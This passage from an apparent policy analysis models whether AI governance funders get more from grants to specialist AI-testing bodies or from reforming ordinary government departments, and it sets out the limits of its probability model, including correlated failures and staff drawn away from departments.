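| Weak departments | Either is enough | 0.029 | 0.004 |

In the country with weak departments, reform has a fivefold advantage if the testers need help from ordinary departments in a crisis, but the testers have a sevenfold advantage if they can manage alone. The foundation should therefore spend its first few weeks finding out whether the testers could handle the crises it fears without that help.

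The size of the existing body matters too. A $10m grant would roughly double CAISI's budget and add only about an eighth to the British institute's. If returns fall as a body grows, the grant should raise S more in the United States. But CAISI's findings had little influence on recent decisions, so the same rise in S may be worth less there.

### Where the model breaks down

Nobody measures S or G. A funder can use ranges instead of single guesses, but this may leave the answer unclear. If S lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and G between 0.3 and 0.7, the target for reform when a response needs both can be anything from 0.075 to 0.35. The chance of displacement is also a guess. When a reader asked GiveWell why it used 20% instead of 1% or 80%, a staff member replied that the figures were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has sometimes checked such guesses by finding out whether programmes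 it turned down got money elsewhere. Funders of AI governance could do the same with little effort if they wrote down their guesses when they rejected a proposal.

G also combines several abilities that need different kinds of spending. A government may act badly because it hires slowly, because its contracts are too rigid, or because no law allows it to stop a dangerous model. Faster hiring would not fix a missing law. Before estimating ΔG, a funder has to find out which of these problems is holding the government back.

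The formulas also assume that the two chances are independent, although the same event can defeat both. If a company refuses to share its model, for example, the testers and the departments may both fail. In the country with weak departments, the formulas give a 0.92 chance of success when only one of the two needs to succeed. If the departments could handle only crises that the testers would have handled anyway, the true chance would be 0.90. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also omit such interactions between their layers. They leave open whether it does more good to reduce particular risks or the underlying weaknesses, such as bad governance, that make many risks worse.

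Leaving out prevention probably makes specialist bodies look less useful than they are, because a developer who fixes a flaw before release may prevent a crisis. Good routine security prevents some crises too, so the omission also understates the value of reform.

One grant can change both S and G. Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit is meant to investigate incidents, which is part of S, and to respond to them, which is part of G. An expert working inside a department can also improve both. In the country with weak testers, a grant that raised S by 0.05 and G by 0.08 would add 0.053 to the chance of success when a response needs both S and G, slightly more than raising S alone by 0.10.

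A specialist grant can also lower G. If the new unit hired its staff from ordinary departments and G fell by 0.05 as a result, the grant in that country would add 0.03 instead of 0.05. A funder should therefore ask where a new unit's recruits will come from before assuming that the unit has no effect on the rest of government.
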